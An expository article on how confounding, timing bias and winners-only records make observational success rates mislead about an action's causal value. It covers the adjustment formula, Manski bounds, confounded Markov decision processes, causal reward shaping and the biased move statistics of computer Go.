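# Confounding in learned proxy objectives: why success rates in observational data mislead about causal value

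## What a success rate measures and what a decision needs to know

Confounding in learned proxy objectives is an error in how a system learns to value its actions. The system learns from records of past runs, such as finished games, and scores an action by how often it occurred together with success. This score mixes the action's effect with the circumstances in which people chose it. If players mostly buy an item when they are already winning, the item will have a high win rate whether or not it helps them.

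Anyone choosing between actions needs to know the effect alone. In a hypothetical example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of cardiovascular death. As a result, aspirin users in the records could die one and a half times as often as non-users. A physician who mistook that ratio for the effect of aspirin would conclude that the drug is harmful and withhold it.

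A program can make the physician's mistake automatically, by turning records into a score and then acting to raise the score. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. The past win rate of an action is a learned proxy: nobody wrote it down as a goal, and the system derived it from data. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it, concerns the same gap between proxy and goal.)

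A trajectory is the full record of one run: the situations, the actions and the outcome. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the behaviour policy is the one, human or machine, that produced the recorded trajectories. A thousand players with different habits can count as one behaviour policy, because as a group they take each action with some frequency in a given situation. Data are observational when people or programs chose their actions for their own reasons and no experimenter assigned them. A log of ordinary play is therefore observational, unlike a log from a program that picked its moves by coin flip.

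### Three probabilities

Three quantities are easy to confuse in such records.

- P(action | win) is the share of winning runs in which the action occurs.
- P(win | action) is the share of runs with the action that end in a win.
- P(win | do(action)) is the chance of winning if somebody set the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances. This is the causal value of the action.

A system that copies the habits of winners uses P(action | win), and one that ranks actions by their win rates uses P(win | action), but choosing an action requires P(win | do(action)).

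In standard notation, X = x means that a variable X takes the value x naturally, and do(X = x) means that somebody fixes it at x (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016, *The Effects of Interventions*). Conditioning on X = x only selects the cases where X happened to be x, whereas intervening changes the system. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which are correlated because both rise in hot weather. Days with low ice cream sales tend to have little crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

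Bayes' rule connects P(action | win) and P(win | action):

P(action | win) = P(win | action) × P(action) / P(win)

Bayes' rule for P(action | win) includes the factor P(action), so an action can be common among winners just because it is popular. If every player does something at the start of every game, it appears in 100% of wins and 100% of losses. Neither P(action | win) nor P(win | action) is enough to calculate P(win | do(action)), which also requires knowing something about why people chose the action.

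### An item that leading players buy

The following figures are invented, and simpler than any real game statistics, but they allow an exact calculation. Half of all games are "ahead" at mid-game, from the point of view of the player in question, and half are "behind". Players buy a certain item in 80% of the ahead games and in 10% of the behind games. The item is slightly harmful. It lowers the chance of winning from 80% to 75% in ahead games and from 25% to 20% in behind games, which is 5 percentage points in both. In 2,000 games the expected counts are these:

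| State at mid-game | Item | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | bought | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| Ahead | not bought | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Behind | bought | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Behind | not bought | 900 | 225 | 25% |

If an analyst ignores the state column, each of the following comparisons makes the item look very good. Players with the item won 620 of 900 games (68.9%), while players without it won 385 of 1,100 (35.0%). The overall win rate was 1,005 out of 2,000 (50.25%). Of the 1,005 winners, 620 bought the item (61.7%), compared with 280 of the 995 losers (28.1%).

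Unlike the success rates, the causal values favor not buying the item. If everybody bought it, players would win 750 of the 1,000 ahead games and 200 of the 1,000 behind games, so P(win | do(buy)) is 950 out of 2,000, or 47.5%. If nobody bought it, players would win 800 and 250, so P(win | do(not buy)) is 52.5%. A system that treated the 68.9% as the causal value of buying and always bought the item would win 47.5% of its games, fewer than the 50.25% that players won in its training records.

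Games with the item have a win rate 33.9 points higher in the record because the item was bought mostly in games that were already ahead. Of the 900 games with the item, 800 were ahead (88.9%), compared with 200 of the 1,100 games without it (18.2%). If the item had no effect, those 900 games would have had a win rate of 73.9%, against 35.0% for the games without it, a gap of 38.9 points. The item actually lowers the win rate by 5 points, which reduces the gap to 33.9 points.

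More games of the same kind would reduce any chance error in the 68.9%, but they would only estimate the same quantity more precisely, and it is the wrong quantity for the decision. Hernán and Robins reserve the term systematic bias for errors like this, which remain even with an infinite sample.

A player in the middle of a game also knows whether she is ahead, so she needs the causal value in her own situation, P(win | do(buy), state). The figures of 47.5% and 52.5% are averages over both states. In this example the averages don't mislead her, because the item lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points in either state. If an item helped leading players and hurt trailing ones, its average effect could be near zero and hide both effects.

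### The confounder and the adjustment formula

The causal diagram for the item has three nodes: the mid-game state, the purchase and the result. An arrow runs from the state to the purchase because players who are ahead buy the item more often, and another runs from the state to the result because they also win more often. The arrow from the purchase to the result represents the item's effect, a loss of 5 points. The item's win rate reflects both this direct effect and a second route, which goes back from the purchase to the state and then forward to the result. The second route is a backdoor path, Hernán and Robins's term for a route that starts with an arrow into the action.

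A confounder influences both the choice of action and the outcome, as the mid-game state does here, and the bias from such a shared cause is called confounding. An older textbook method looked for confounders mainly by correlation, selecting variables that are associated with both the action and the outcome and do not lie on the path between them. Hernán and Robins reject this method because some variables that pass the test cause neither the action nor the outcome, and adjusting for them can introduce bias where there was none. The causal diagram has to come first, and drawing it requires knowledge of how people made their choices.

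Pearl and colleagues describe an intervention as surgery on the diagram. Fixing the purchase from outside removes every arrow into it, because the state of the game no longer has any say in whether the player buys. Two things stay as they were. The proportion of ahead and behind games is the same, since the purchase comes after mid-game and cannot change it. The chance of winning for a given state and a given purchase is also the same, since the game responds to the item in the same way whoever decided on it. From these two facts follows the adjustment formula, in which a is the action and s ranges over the states:

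P(win | do(a)) = Σ_s P(win | a, s) P(s)

The causal value of an action here is the average of its win rates in each state, weighted by how common each state is among all games. This gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 47.5% with the item and 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 52.5% without it. An analyst could compute both values from the observational record alone if it included the mid-game state.

It is worth setting the raw win rate beside this. By ordinary probability,

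P(win | a) = Σ_s P(win | a, s) P(s | a)

and the only difference is in the weights. The raw rate for the item weights the ahead games by 88.9%, their share among buyers, where the adjustment formula weights them by 50%, their share among all games. If players bought the item equally often in both states, P(s | a) would equal P(s) and the two formulas would agree. Random assignment guarantees exactly that, which is why a randomised experiment needs no adjustment.

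The analyst can also get this result without averaging over states, by giving each game a weight of one divided by the probability of the action chosen in that state. An ahead game with the item gets a weight of 1/0.8, and a behind game with the item gets 1/0.1. The 600 and 20 wins become 750 and 200, which makes 950 wins in 2,000 games, or 47.5% again. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and Hernán and Robins prove that it always agrees with the adjustment formula (which they call standardization) when every action has some chance of occurring in every state. The weights show how much the estimate can depend on a few unusual games, since each of the 20 wins by trailing buyers counts as ten.

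Adjustment can also show that an action that looks harmful is helpful. Pearl and colleagues work through a record of 700 patients in which sex influences both who takes a drug and who recovers. The drug seems harmful in the pooled record, but after adjustment for sex, the recovery rate would be 83.2% if everybody took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did. This reversal between the pooled figures and the figures for each sex is an example of Simpson's paradox, which the item shows in the opposite direction.

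The formula gives the causal value only if, within each recorded state, the games with the action and the games without it are alike in every other respect that matters for winning. The invented example meets this condition by construction. If skilled players also tended to buy the item, the condition would fail, and the analyst would have to record skill as well. A causal value is identifiable when unlimited data and the stated assumptions would together determine it uniquely.

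The action must also be specific enough for do(action) to have one meaning. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he does not, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value for him. A purchase in a game has a milder form of this problem. "Not buying" doesn't specify what the player does with the money instead, and the causal value could depend on that.

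It is also wrong to adjust for everything in the record. Suppose a random set of players buys another item early in the game, and it raises their chance of being ahead at mid-game from 50% to 70%. The item has no effect after that, so players win 80% of the games in which they are ahead and 25% of those in which they are behind, with or without it. Buyers then win 63.5% of their games and non-buyers 52.5%, and since the purchase was random, the 11-point difference is the true effect. But within each mid-game state, buyers and non-buyers win equally often. An analyst who adjusted for the state would conclude that the item is worthless, because the adjustment removes the route by which the item works. Pearl and colleagues give the example of a drug that acts through blood pressure, where the correct analysis does not adjust for blood pressure measured at the end of the study. Whether to adjust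 for the mid-game state depends on whether the purchase came before or after it, because the state confounds later purchases but is a result of earlier ones.

### Timing bias

Sometimes the confounder is how far a run has progressed. Timing bias arises when an action can only occur, or mostly occurs, at a stage where success is already more likely or less likely than at other stages.

Suppose a run must pass three checkpoints, with a one-half chance of passing each. Every run that passes the second checkpoint then includes a certain gesture, which has no effect on success. Out of 800 runs, 400 end at the first checkpoint and 200 at the second. The remaining 200 include the gesture, and 100 of them succeed. Runs with the gesture succeed 50% of the time, runs without it never succeed, and the rate for all runs is 12.5%. The 50% measures only the chance of passing the last checkpoint, which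 is the same with or without the gesture. The gesture looks indispensable because it occurs only in runs that have already passed the first two checkpoints.

Epidemiologists have warned about this error, which they call immortal-time bias, since the 1970s. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. A researcher pairs each laureate with a scientist of the same sex and era who worked at the same institution and published similar work at the same time, and compares how long they lived after publication. The prize usually comes long after the discovery, and a scientist has to be alive to receive it, so those who died early can appear only among the controls. In the paper's diagram, survival up to the award has arrows to both the prize and later survival,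 which makes it a confounder in the ordinary sense. Passing the second checkpoint is a confounder for the gesture in the same way.

In medicine, the error can affect judgements about treatment. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* includes a comparison of surgery with no surgery for lung cancer in elderly people, where patients had up to six months after diagnosis to have the operation. If researchers group patients by whether they had surgery in that time, everyone in the surgery group survived until the operation, and anyone who died before a planned operation is counted in the no-surgery group. According to *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, the treated patients in such a study will seem to live longer regardless of how well the treatment works. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* includes a scenario close to the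 checkpoint example, with two time points, a constant risk and a treatment that has no effect. Treatment starts only at the second time point, so everyone who has the event at the first counts as a non-user.

An analyst can start the clock later for those who acted, so that the time they had to survive no longer counts in their favour. Yang and colleagues show that this removes only part of the laureates' advantage, because the groups still differ in who lived long enough to be in them. It removes none of the advantage in the checkpoint example, where runs with the gesture succeed 50% of the time when measured from the gesture onwards, and runs without it still never succeed when measured from the start.

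Recording the stage does not fix the comparison here either. The adjustment formula requires the success rate of runs that passed the second checkpoint but left out the gesture. There are no such runs, so the formula is undefined. This violates the condition that Hernán and Robins call positivity, which requires each action being compared to have a nonzero probability in every situation the question covers.

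Now suppose that half of the runs that pass the second checkpoint, chosen at random, skip the gesture. Of 800 runs, 100 pass the checkpoint and include the gesture, 100 pass it and skip the gesture, and 50 in each group succeed. The raw comparison is still badly wrong, at 50% with the gesture against 7.1% (50 of 700) without it. But among runs that passed the second checkpoint, the success rate is 50% either way, so the gesture is useless. The 600 runs that ended earlier can be left out of this comparison because the question is only what the gesture does for a run that gets far enough to make it.

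### Records that keep only the winners

Many records, such as collections of winning games or sets of successful solutions, leave out failures, which creates a problem beyond confounding. In a record of only wins, every action has a win rate of 100%, so win rates can't be used to compare actions. The record does show how common each action is among wins, P(action | win), but this can be high because the action is useful or merely because it is popular.

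In the item example, the winners' record consists of 620 players with the item and 385 without. It omits the 995 losers, 280 of whom bought the item. If 895 of the losers had bought it, the winners' record would be the same, but the win rate would be 40.9% with the item and 79.4% without. Someone who saw only the winners' games could not tell these two cases apart. The gesture at the checkpoints is a more extreme example. All the successful runs include it, so a system that looked for what winners have in common would rank it first.

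One outside number, the share of all players who bought the item, is enough to recover the raw win rates. If that share is 45%, then the item's share among winners, 61.7%, is 1.37 times its share among all players, and by Bayes' rule its win rate is 1.37 times the overall win rate. But this only recovers the same confounded 68.9%. Missing the losers' games and confounding are separate problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. If a coin flip decides who buys the item, there is no confounding, and buyers make up 47.5% of the winners. We can conclude from this that the item does harm only if we also know that the coin gave it to 50% of players, which we can't learn from the winners' games alone.

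In Hernán and Robins's terms, this is selection bias, which comes from restricting the analysis according to something that the action (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it) both influence. They point out that random assignment protects against confounding but not against selection that happens afterwards, as in the coin example above.

A record can also mislead when it omits only some of the failures. Yang and colleagues consider a version of the Nobel study that excludes everyone who died before 75. If the prize prolongs life, some laureates in poor health will live past 75 because of it, while scientists in equally poor health without a prize will more often die earlier and be excluded. The surviving laureates are then in worse health, on average, than the surviving controls, which biases the comparison against the prize. If the prize has no effect on survival, this bias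 does not arise. Similarly, a collection of games that omits early defeats could understate the value of an action whose main use is to prevent them.

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in practice. Some hold that outcome records alone cannot give causal value. Others find biased win rates useful as quick guides in game search, and some defend imitating what winners did. Still others, drawing on Goodhart's law, think the main danger lies in acting on the proxy.

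## The case that outcome records alone cannot give causal value

An analyst could compute the causal values in the item example because the record had a column for the mid-game state. Many records lack such a column. Players react to things no log contains, and doctors act on impressions they never write in the patient's file. Researchers in causal inference hold that if the behaviour policy used unrecorded information like this, no amount of data will determine the causal value, whatever the method.

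*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) builds on a hierarchy named after Judea Pearl, which divides questions into seeing, doing and imagining. P(win | action) belongs to seeing and P(win | do(action)) to doing. Imagining concerns a single past case, such as whether a player who lost with the item would have won without it. Records of other people's choices are data about seeing, and they can answer a question about doing only with assumptions about what led to those choices.

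The usual assumption is no unobserved confounding, meaning that the record contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call this assumption "fundamentally unverifiable", since a test would need the outcomes of actions that people did not take. Their main example is hormone therapy after menopause. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, the therapy seemed to reduce coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously frequent in it. Kallus and Zhou attribute the difference to confounding.

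### Two worlds with the same record

Without the state column, the 2,000 games of the item example look like this:

| | Won | Lost | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item bought | 620 | 280 | 900 | 68.9% |
| Item not bought | 385 | 715 | 1,100 | 35.0% |

The hidden mid-game state could have produced this table if players bought the item mostly when they were ahead and the item lowered their chance of winning by 5 points.

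In a second hypothetical world, nobody is ahead or behind. Every player has a 45% chance of buying the item, for reasons unrelated to winning, such as liking the picture on it. The item raises the chance of winning from 35.0% to 68.9%. In 2,000 games we expect 900 purchases with 620 wins among them, and 385 wins among the other 1,100 players, which gives the same table as the first world.

The two worlds agree on every proportion in the record, so a million more games would not distinguish them. Any procedure that takes only the record as input must give the same advice in both. If it recommends the item, players in the first world win 47.5% of their games when they could have won 52.5%. If it advises against the item, players in the second world win 35.0% when they could have won 68.9%.

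This is enough to prove that the causal value is not identifiable from the table. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) defines a quantity in general as non-identifiable if two models that fit the data and the stated assumptions give it different values. To choose between the worlds, an analyst needs a fact from outside the table. For example, if the game's designers confirmed that a lottery decides who gets the item, the analyst could rule out the first world.

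### What the record still rules out

The economist Charles Manski studied how much can be concluded without any assumption about why people chose as they did. The 900 players who bought the item won 620 games, and they would still have won these if everybody had bought it. Nobody knows how the other 1,100 players would have done with the item. They might have lost every game or won every game, so the number of wins if everybody bought it is between 620 and 1,720 out of 2,000. P(win | do(buy)) therefore lies between 31% and 86%.

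The same reasoning applies to not buying. The 1,100 non-buyers won 385 games, and the 900 buyers might have won anywhere from none to all of theirs, which puts P(win | do(not buy)) between 19.25% and 64.25%. In general,

P(win, a) ≤ P(win | do(a)) ≤ P(win, a) + P(not a)

where P(win, a) is the share of all games that include the action and end in a win.

The effect of the item is smallest if buying has its lowest possible value and not buying its highest, and largest in the opposite case. It therefore lies between −33.25 and +66.75 points. The effects in the two worlds, −5 and +33.9, are both inside this range. A confidence interval shrinks as the number of games grows, but the record alone cannot narrow this range, even with infinitely many games.

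### Hidden information in a sequence of decisions

Most runs involve many decisions, and hidden information can affect each of them. The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the reward and of the next state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use a version called the confounded Markov decision process. At each step h, nature draws a hidden value U, which enters three functions:

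- the demonstrator's choice of action, X = β(S, U);
- the reward, Y = r(S, X, U);
- the next state, S′ = τ(S, X, U).

The record contains S, X and Y but not U. A learner that later acts in the same environment cannot observe U either, so its policy can depend only on S. When the learner acts, its policy replaces β, which removes U's effect on the action but not on the reward or the next state. The model covers only cases where a new U is drawn at every step. A player's skill, which lasts for the whole game, would not fit unless the record included it as part of the state.

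Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to cross a hallway in small or big steps, earning a point each time it moves forward. When the robot is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step leaves it in place and makes it unstable. When it is unstable, the right step size is small or big with equal probability each time. A step of the right size moves the robot forward and makes it stable, while a step of the wrong size loses a point and leaves it unstable. The robot can't sense which size is right, so its best policy is to take small steps and never become unstable.

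The demonstrators can sense which step size is right. When the competent demonstrator is unstable, it always takes the right step, so every small step it takes from an unstable state restores balance. The incompetent demonstrator always takes the wrong step, so none of its small steps from an unstable state succeed. The success rate for a small step from an unstable state is therefore 100% in the first record and 0% in the second. The causal value is 50%, because a robot that took a small step without knowing the right size would succeed half the time.

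These errors carry over into estimates of a state's value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state on. For a robot that acts as well as it can, Li and colleagues put the value at the start of the hallway at 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable. Standard methods applied to the competent demonstrator's record give 10 for both states, as if balance did not matter. The same methods give −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one when applied to the incompetent demonstrator's record, as if balance were harmful.

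Confounding doesn't explain all of this. The paper's appendix describes the values from the two records as the demonstrators' own average returns, and an incompetent demonstrator would earn little even if the robot could see everything the demonstrator saw. The figures of 5.0 and 5.5 also need some caution, because they don't match the printed rules. Under those rules, a stable robot that takes only small steps earns one point on each of ten moves, for a total of 10, and an unstable one can expect 9. Both calculations still give stability the higher value.

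### Shaping rewards learned from such records

Wrong state values matter when a programmer uses them to guide further learning. An agent that learns by trial and error can learn very slowly if rewards are rare, and reward shaping speeds up learning by adding rewards along the way. Careless extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. For example, a robot that got a bonus each time it regained its balance could collect bonuses by stumbling on purpose.

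Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The programmer gives every state a number φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

A robot gains the difference in potential when it becomes stable and loses the same amount when it becomes unstable again. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end of the run is zero, the extra rewards add up to −φ(first state), which no action can change. Every policy's total reward from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

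This guarantee holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one, but it covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. Li and colleagues restate an earlier result that, for a fixed sequence of experiences, an agent learning with shaping arrives at the same policies as one learning without shaping whose value estimates start at φ. A bad potential is therefore equivalent to a bad first guess, which enough experience can correct but which influences what the agent tries until then.

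The natural choice for φ is the value of the state. With the values of 5.0 and 5.5, the robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for becoming stable. With the values from the competent demonstrator, it gets no bonus. With the values from the incompetent demonstrator, it gets −42 − (−23) = −19, a large penalty for becoming stable.

### An upper bound on the value of each state

Li and colleagues replace the biased values with an upper bound, which they obtain by applying Manski's reasoning at every step. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. Their Causal Bellman Optimality Equation is

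V̄(s) = max over x of [ P(x | s) × ( R̃(s, x) + E[V̄(s′)] ) + P(not x | s) × ( b + max V̄(s′) ) ]

with these parts:

- V̄(s) is the upper bound for state s. The algorithm starts at the last step of the run and works backwards.
- P(x | s) is the share of recorded visits to s in which the demonstrator took action x.
- R̃(s, x) is the average reward on those visits, and E[V̄(s′)] is the average bound of the states that followed.
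- P(not x | s) is the share of visits in which the demonstrator did something else. Nobody knows what x would have led to on these occasions.
- b is the highest possible reward and max V̄(s′) the bound of the best possible next state, so the equation assumes the best outcome wherever the record has no answer.

For a single decision with no later states, this is the upper Manski bound. With the item's figures, 0.45 × 0.689 + 0.55 × 1 gives 86% again.

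An upper bound suits a learner that can still experiment. If a state's potential is too high, the learner visits the state and finds out, but if it is too low, the learner may avoid a good state for a long time. Li and colleagues prove that combining their bounds with a standard exploration algorithm gives a tighter limit on the total reward lost while learning than the algorithm alone. The limit grows with the fifth power of the length of a run for state-action pairs that the bounds expose as poor early on, and with the sixth power for the remaining pairs.

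For the robot, the method gives potentials of 9.0 (unstable) and 9.5 (stable) in the paper's text, and 7.6 and 9.3 in its appendix. Both pairs reward balance and are higher than 5.0 and 5.5, but both stable-state values are below the 10 that the printed rules allow. In practice, the method skips any action that a demonstrator never took in a given state, although the equation would give that action the full optimistic value. If the skipped action is the best one, the result may not be an upper bound. The competent demonstrator always takes a big step when stable, so its record contains no example of the small step that is best for the robot.

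### Tests in grid worlds and simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where wind can blow an agent off course. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and 1 point if it touches lava, and it gains 0.2 for each coin. The demonstrators could sense the wind but the learner could not. In one world a strong north wind blows 80% of the time, and one demonstrator crosses near the lava only when the air is still. The crossing looks safe in its record because the record does not include the wind. For each world the researchers collected data from three demonstrators of different quality, and they averaged the learning curves over three random seeds. The table shows the share of states in which the final policy was optimal:

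| Method | Empty world | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the causal bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Shaping with the highest recorded value | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Shaping with the average recorded value | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| Shaping with the lowest recorded value | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| BCQ, a neural network trained on the records | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
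| Shaping combined with BCQ | 88% | 31% | 22% | 3% |
| No shaping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The causal bound has a clear advantage in the three lava worlds, where a route that is safe for the demonstrators can be deadly for the learner, but none in the empty world, where the wind does little harm. The row without shaping is a weak comparison because that algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts from estimates that are far too high for these worlds. The rows with recorded values are more informative because they use the same learner and data. They show that a confounded potential can do serious damage within 20,000 training steps in the lava worlds, despite the guarantee about the best policy. But the researchers designed these tiny environments to have this problem, so the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

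In a follow-up, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) had to approximate the equation for continuous control, where states and actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles and forces. They use a probability density because any single exact action has probability zero in a continuous range. They average over the demonstrators' typical actions where the equation calls for the best one, and they look for the best next state only nearby. Their proof that the result is an upper bound covers the exact equation, not these approximations.

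They tested it in 18 settings, based on four simulated walking or hopping robots and two tasks for a robotic hand. In each setting they hid one or more sensor readings from the learner, but the recorded data came from agents that had them all. On a scale where the same learner without shaping scores 1.00, the causal bound had a mean score of 1.29. Two other ways of deriving potentials from the records, which ignore confounding, scored 0.96 and 0.85. In the one-legged Hopper without its thigh-joint angle, the average score over five seeds rose from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with all its sensors.

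The average gain depends heavily on a few settings. In one, a Hopper without four velocity readings, the score rose from 372 to 1,442, with a standard deviation of 1,449 across seeds. Without this setting, the average gain would be 1.14. The average of the middle half of the results was 1.09. When the researchers hid all four of the Hopper's position readings, the causal bound made no difference (305 against 304), and in one setting with the four-legged Ant it did worse than no shaping (2,963 against 3,750). The researchers also multiplied the shaping reward by a factor tuned for each robot. For the Ant and the HalfCheetah, the best factor was 0.001, the smallest they tried.

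A learner with a memory of its earlier observations had a higher mean score, 1.93, but it failed in many of the more complex settings, and the mean of the middle half of its scores was only 0.88. In the HalfCheetah task without one angle reading, it scored 7,957, while the method using the causal bound scored 2,055. In that case, the learner could evidently recover part of the hidden information from the sequence of observations, which improved the score far more than bounding that information's influence did.

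### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

The item example also shows why many researchers find worst-case bounds unhelpful. For any choice between two actions with a win or a loss as the outcome, the range for the effect is exactly 100 percentage points wide. The win rate if everyone bought the item is uncertain by 55 points because 55% of players did not buy it, and the win rate if nobody bought it is uncertain by 45 points because 45% did. These two shares always add up to 100%. The range also always includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show whether an action helps. At the lower end, every buyer who lost would have won without the item, and every non-buyer who won would have lost with it, so the effect can't be positive. By the same logic, it can't be negative at the upper end. Kallus and Zhou call decision rules based on these bounds "highly conservative".

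One reply is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden information may influence the choice. Kallus and Zhou use a sensitivity model from the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, in which hidden information may multiply or divide the odds of an action in the record by at most a number Γ (gamma). The odds are the chance that people take the action divided by the chance that they don't. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and if Γ is infinite, there is no limit.

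Suppose Γ is 2 for the item. Then the non-buyers, had they bought it, would have lost between half and twice as often as the buyers did. The buyers lost 31.1% of their games, so the non-buyers would have lost between 15.6% and 62.2%. If everybody bought the item, the win rate would be between 51.8% and 77.4%. If nobody bought it, a similar calculation gives a win rate between 27.1% and 49.6%. The ranges no longer overlap, and the item appears to raise the win rate by at least 2.2 percentage points.

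In the world with the hidden mid-game state, this conclusion is false. Players who are behind have odds of buying the item of 1 to 9, while the odds in the whole record are 9 to 11, about 7.4 times as high. If the analyst allows for a Γ of this size, the effect lies between roughly −24 and +62 points, so the record is again not enough to decide whether to buy the item. The analyst can conclude that the item helps only if Γ is below about 2.1.

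Nobody can estimate Γ from the record, for the same reason that nobody can verify the absence of confounding. Kallus and Zhou suggest judging its size by measuring how much recorded variables such as age or sex change the odds of a treatment, then asking whether an unrecorded variable could plausibly matter as much. They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current medical practice. If Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, this policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error that vanishes with more data. In a partly simulated case study built on the hormone data, standard methods produced harmful policies, while their method could improve on the baseline.

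Some of the width of the bounds comes from the algorithms. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) reports that earlier methods for this model produced more pessimistic bounds than its assumptions required. Dorn and Guo derived the exact bounds in 2022. Long sequences of decisions are a harder problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if hidden information can influence every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of decisions. For realistic values of Γ, they become uninformative after a few steps. They remain manageable if only one decision can be confounded.

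Additional data can narrow the bounds if they come from people who chose differently. The robot is an extreme case. When the competent demonstrator is unstable, it takes a small step half the time and always succeeds, so the causal success rate of a small step is at least 50%. The incompetent demonstrator takes a small step half the time and always fails, so the rate is at most 50%. Each record alone leaves a range of 50 points, but together they fix the rate at 50%. Li and colleagues apply this principle by computing a bound from each data set and keeping the lowest. This works only if all the demonstrators faced the same environment, and demonstrators with similar habits would add little.

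An instrumental variable, which changes how often people take an action but has no other influence on the outcome, can also narrow the bounds. If the game gave some players, chosen at random, a discount on the item, and 90% of them bought it, their games alone would determine P(win | do(buy)) to within 10 percentage points. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) recommends such variables because the usefulness of a rule derived from bounds depends heavily on how wide the bounds are.

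Wide bounds are less of a problem for a learner that uses them only to decide what to try. Suppose its own trials show that it wins 70% of games with the item. It can then stop testing games without the item, since no hidden cause could raise their win rate above 64.25%. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* uses bounds this way, and it warns that a learner that starts from the raw record can do worse than one that ignores it. If the bounds are valid but loose, the learner wastes some trials, but its own data correct the estimate.

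Doctors can't experiment so freely. For such cases, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reverses the equation by assuming the worst reward and the worst next state wherever the record doesn't show them, which gives a lower bound. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy of acting only when the lower bound exceeds some threshold. In the item example, a cautious analyst who made no further assumptions would never recommend a change, because players already win 50.25% of their games and the record guarantees only 31% if everybody buys the item and 19.25% if nobody does.

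## The case for biased win rates as quick guides: computer Go

A learner that can run its own trials can start from a biased estimate, provided that the estimate usually ranks better options higher and is given less weight as results come in. For about a decade, the strongest computer Go programs worked this way. They scored a move by its win rate across all simulated games in which it was played, however early or late, although their programmers knew that this score was biased.

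In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19×19 lines, or 9×9 in a smaller version. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player with more territory at the end wins. Simple measures such as counting pieces give a reasonable idea of who is winning in checkers or chess, but they are almost useless in Go.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search does without such measures by playing thousands of simulated games from the current position to the end. The program stores a tree of positions, with the average result of each move tried in each position. Inside the tree, it picks the move with the best average, usually after adding a bonus for rarely tried moves. Once a game leaves the tree, the program finishes it with a fast, largely random sequence of moves called a playout. It then adds one new position to the tree and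 updates the averages along the path. UCT, the best-known version with a bonus, converges to perfect play given unlimited time and memory.

These averages are not confounded. The program chooses each move based only on the position, which the tree records in full, so no hidden circumstance can influence both the move and the result. But they take many simulations to become accurate. An empty 9×9 board has 81 possible first moves, so 3,000 simulations spread evenly would give each move only 37 games. An average over 37 evenly matched games has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good move from a slightly better one.

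### All moves as first

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) had already used a quicker statistic. The paper applied simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the slow cooling of materials, to Go. Its program, Gobble, valued a move by the average result of all random games in which the move occurred at any time. This is the all-moves-as-first (AMAF) heuristic. Gobble was weak, at around 25 kyu on a scale where beginners start at 30 kyu and improve towards 1 kyu.

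Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, brought AMAF into tree search under the name rapid action value estimation (RAVE). They gave a fuller account in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (2011). If z is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the two values of a move a in position s are:

- Q(s, a), the expected z if the player makes move a immediately;
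- Q̃(s, a), the expected z given that the player makes move a immediately or at any later turn.

The difference between them is the bias B, which depends on both the position and the move:

Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

B is larger for some moves than for others. If it were the same for every move, it would do no harm, because the program only needs to know which move is best.

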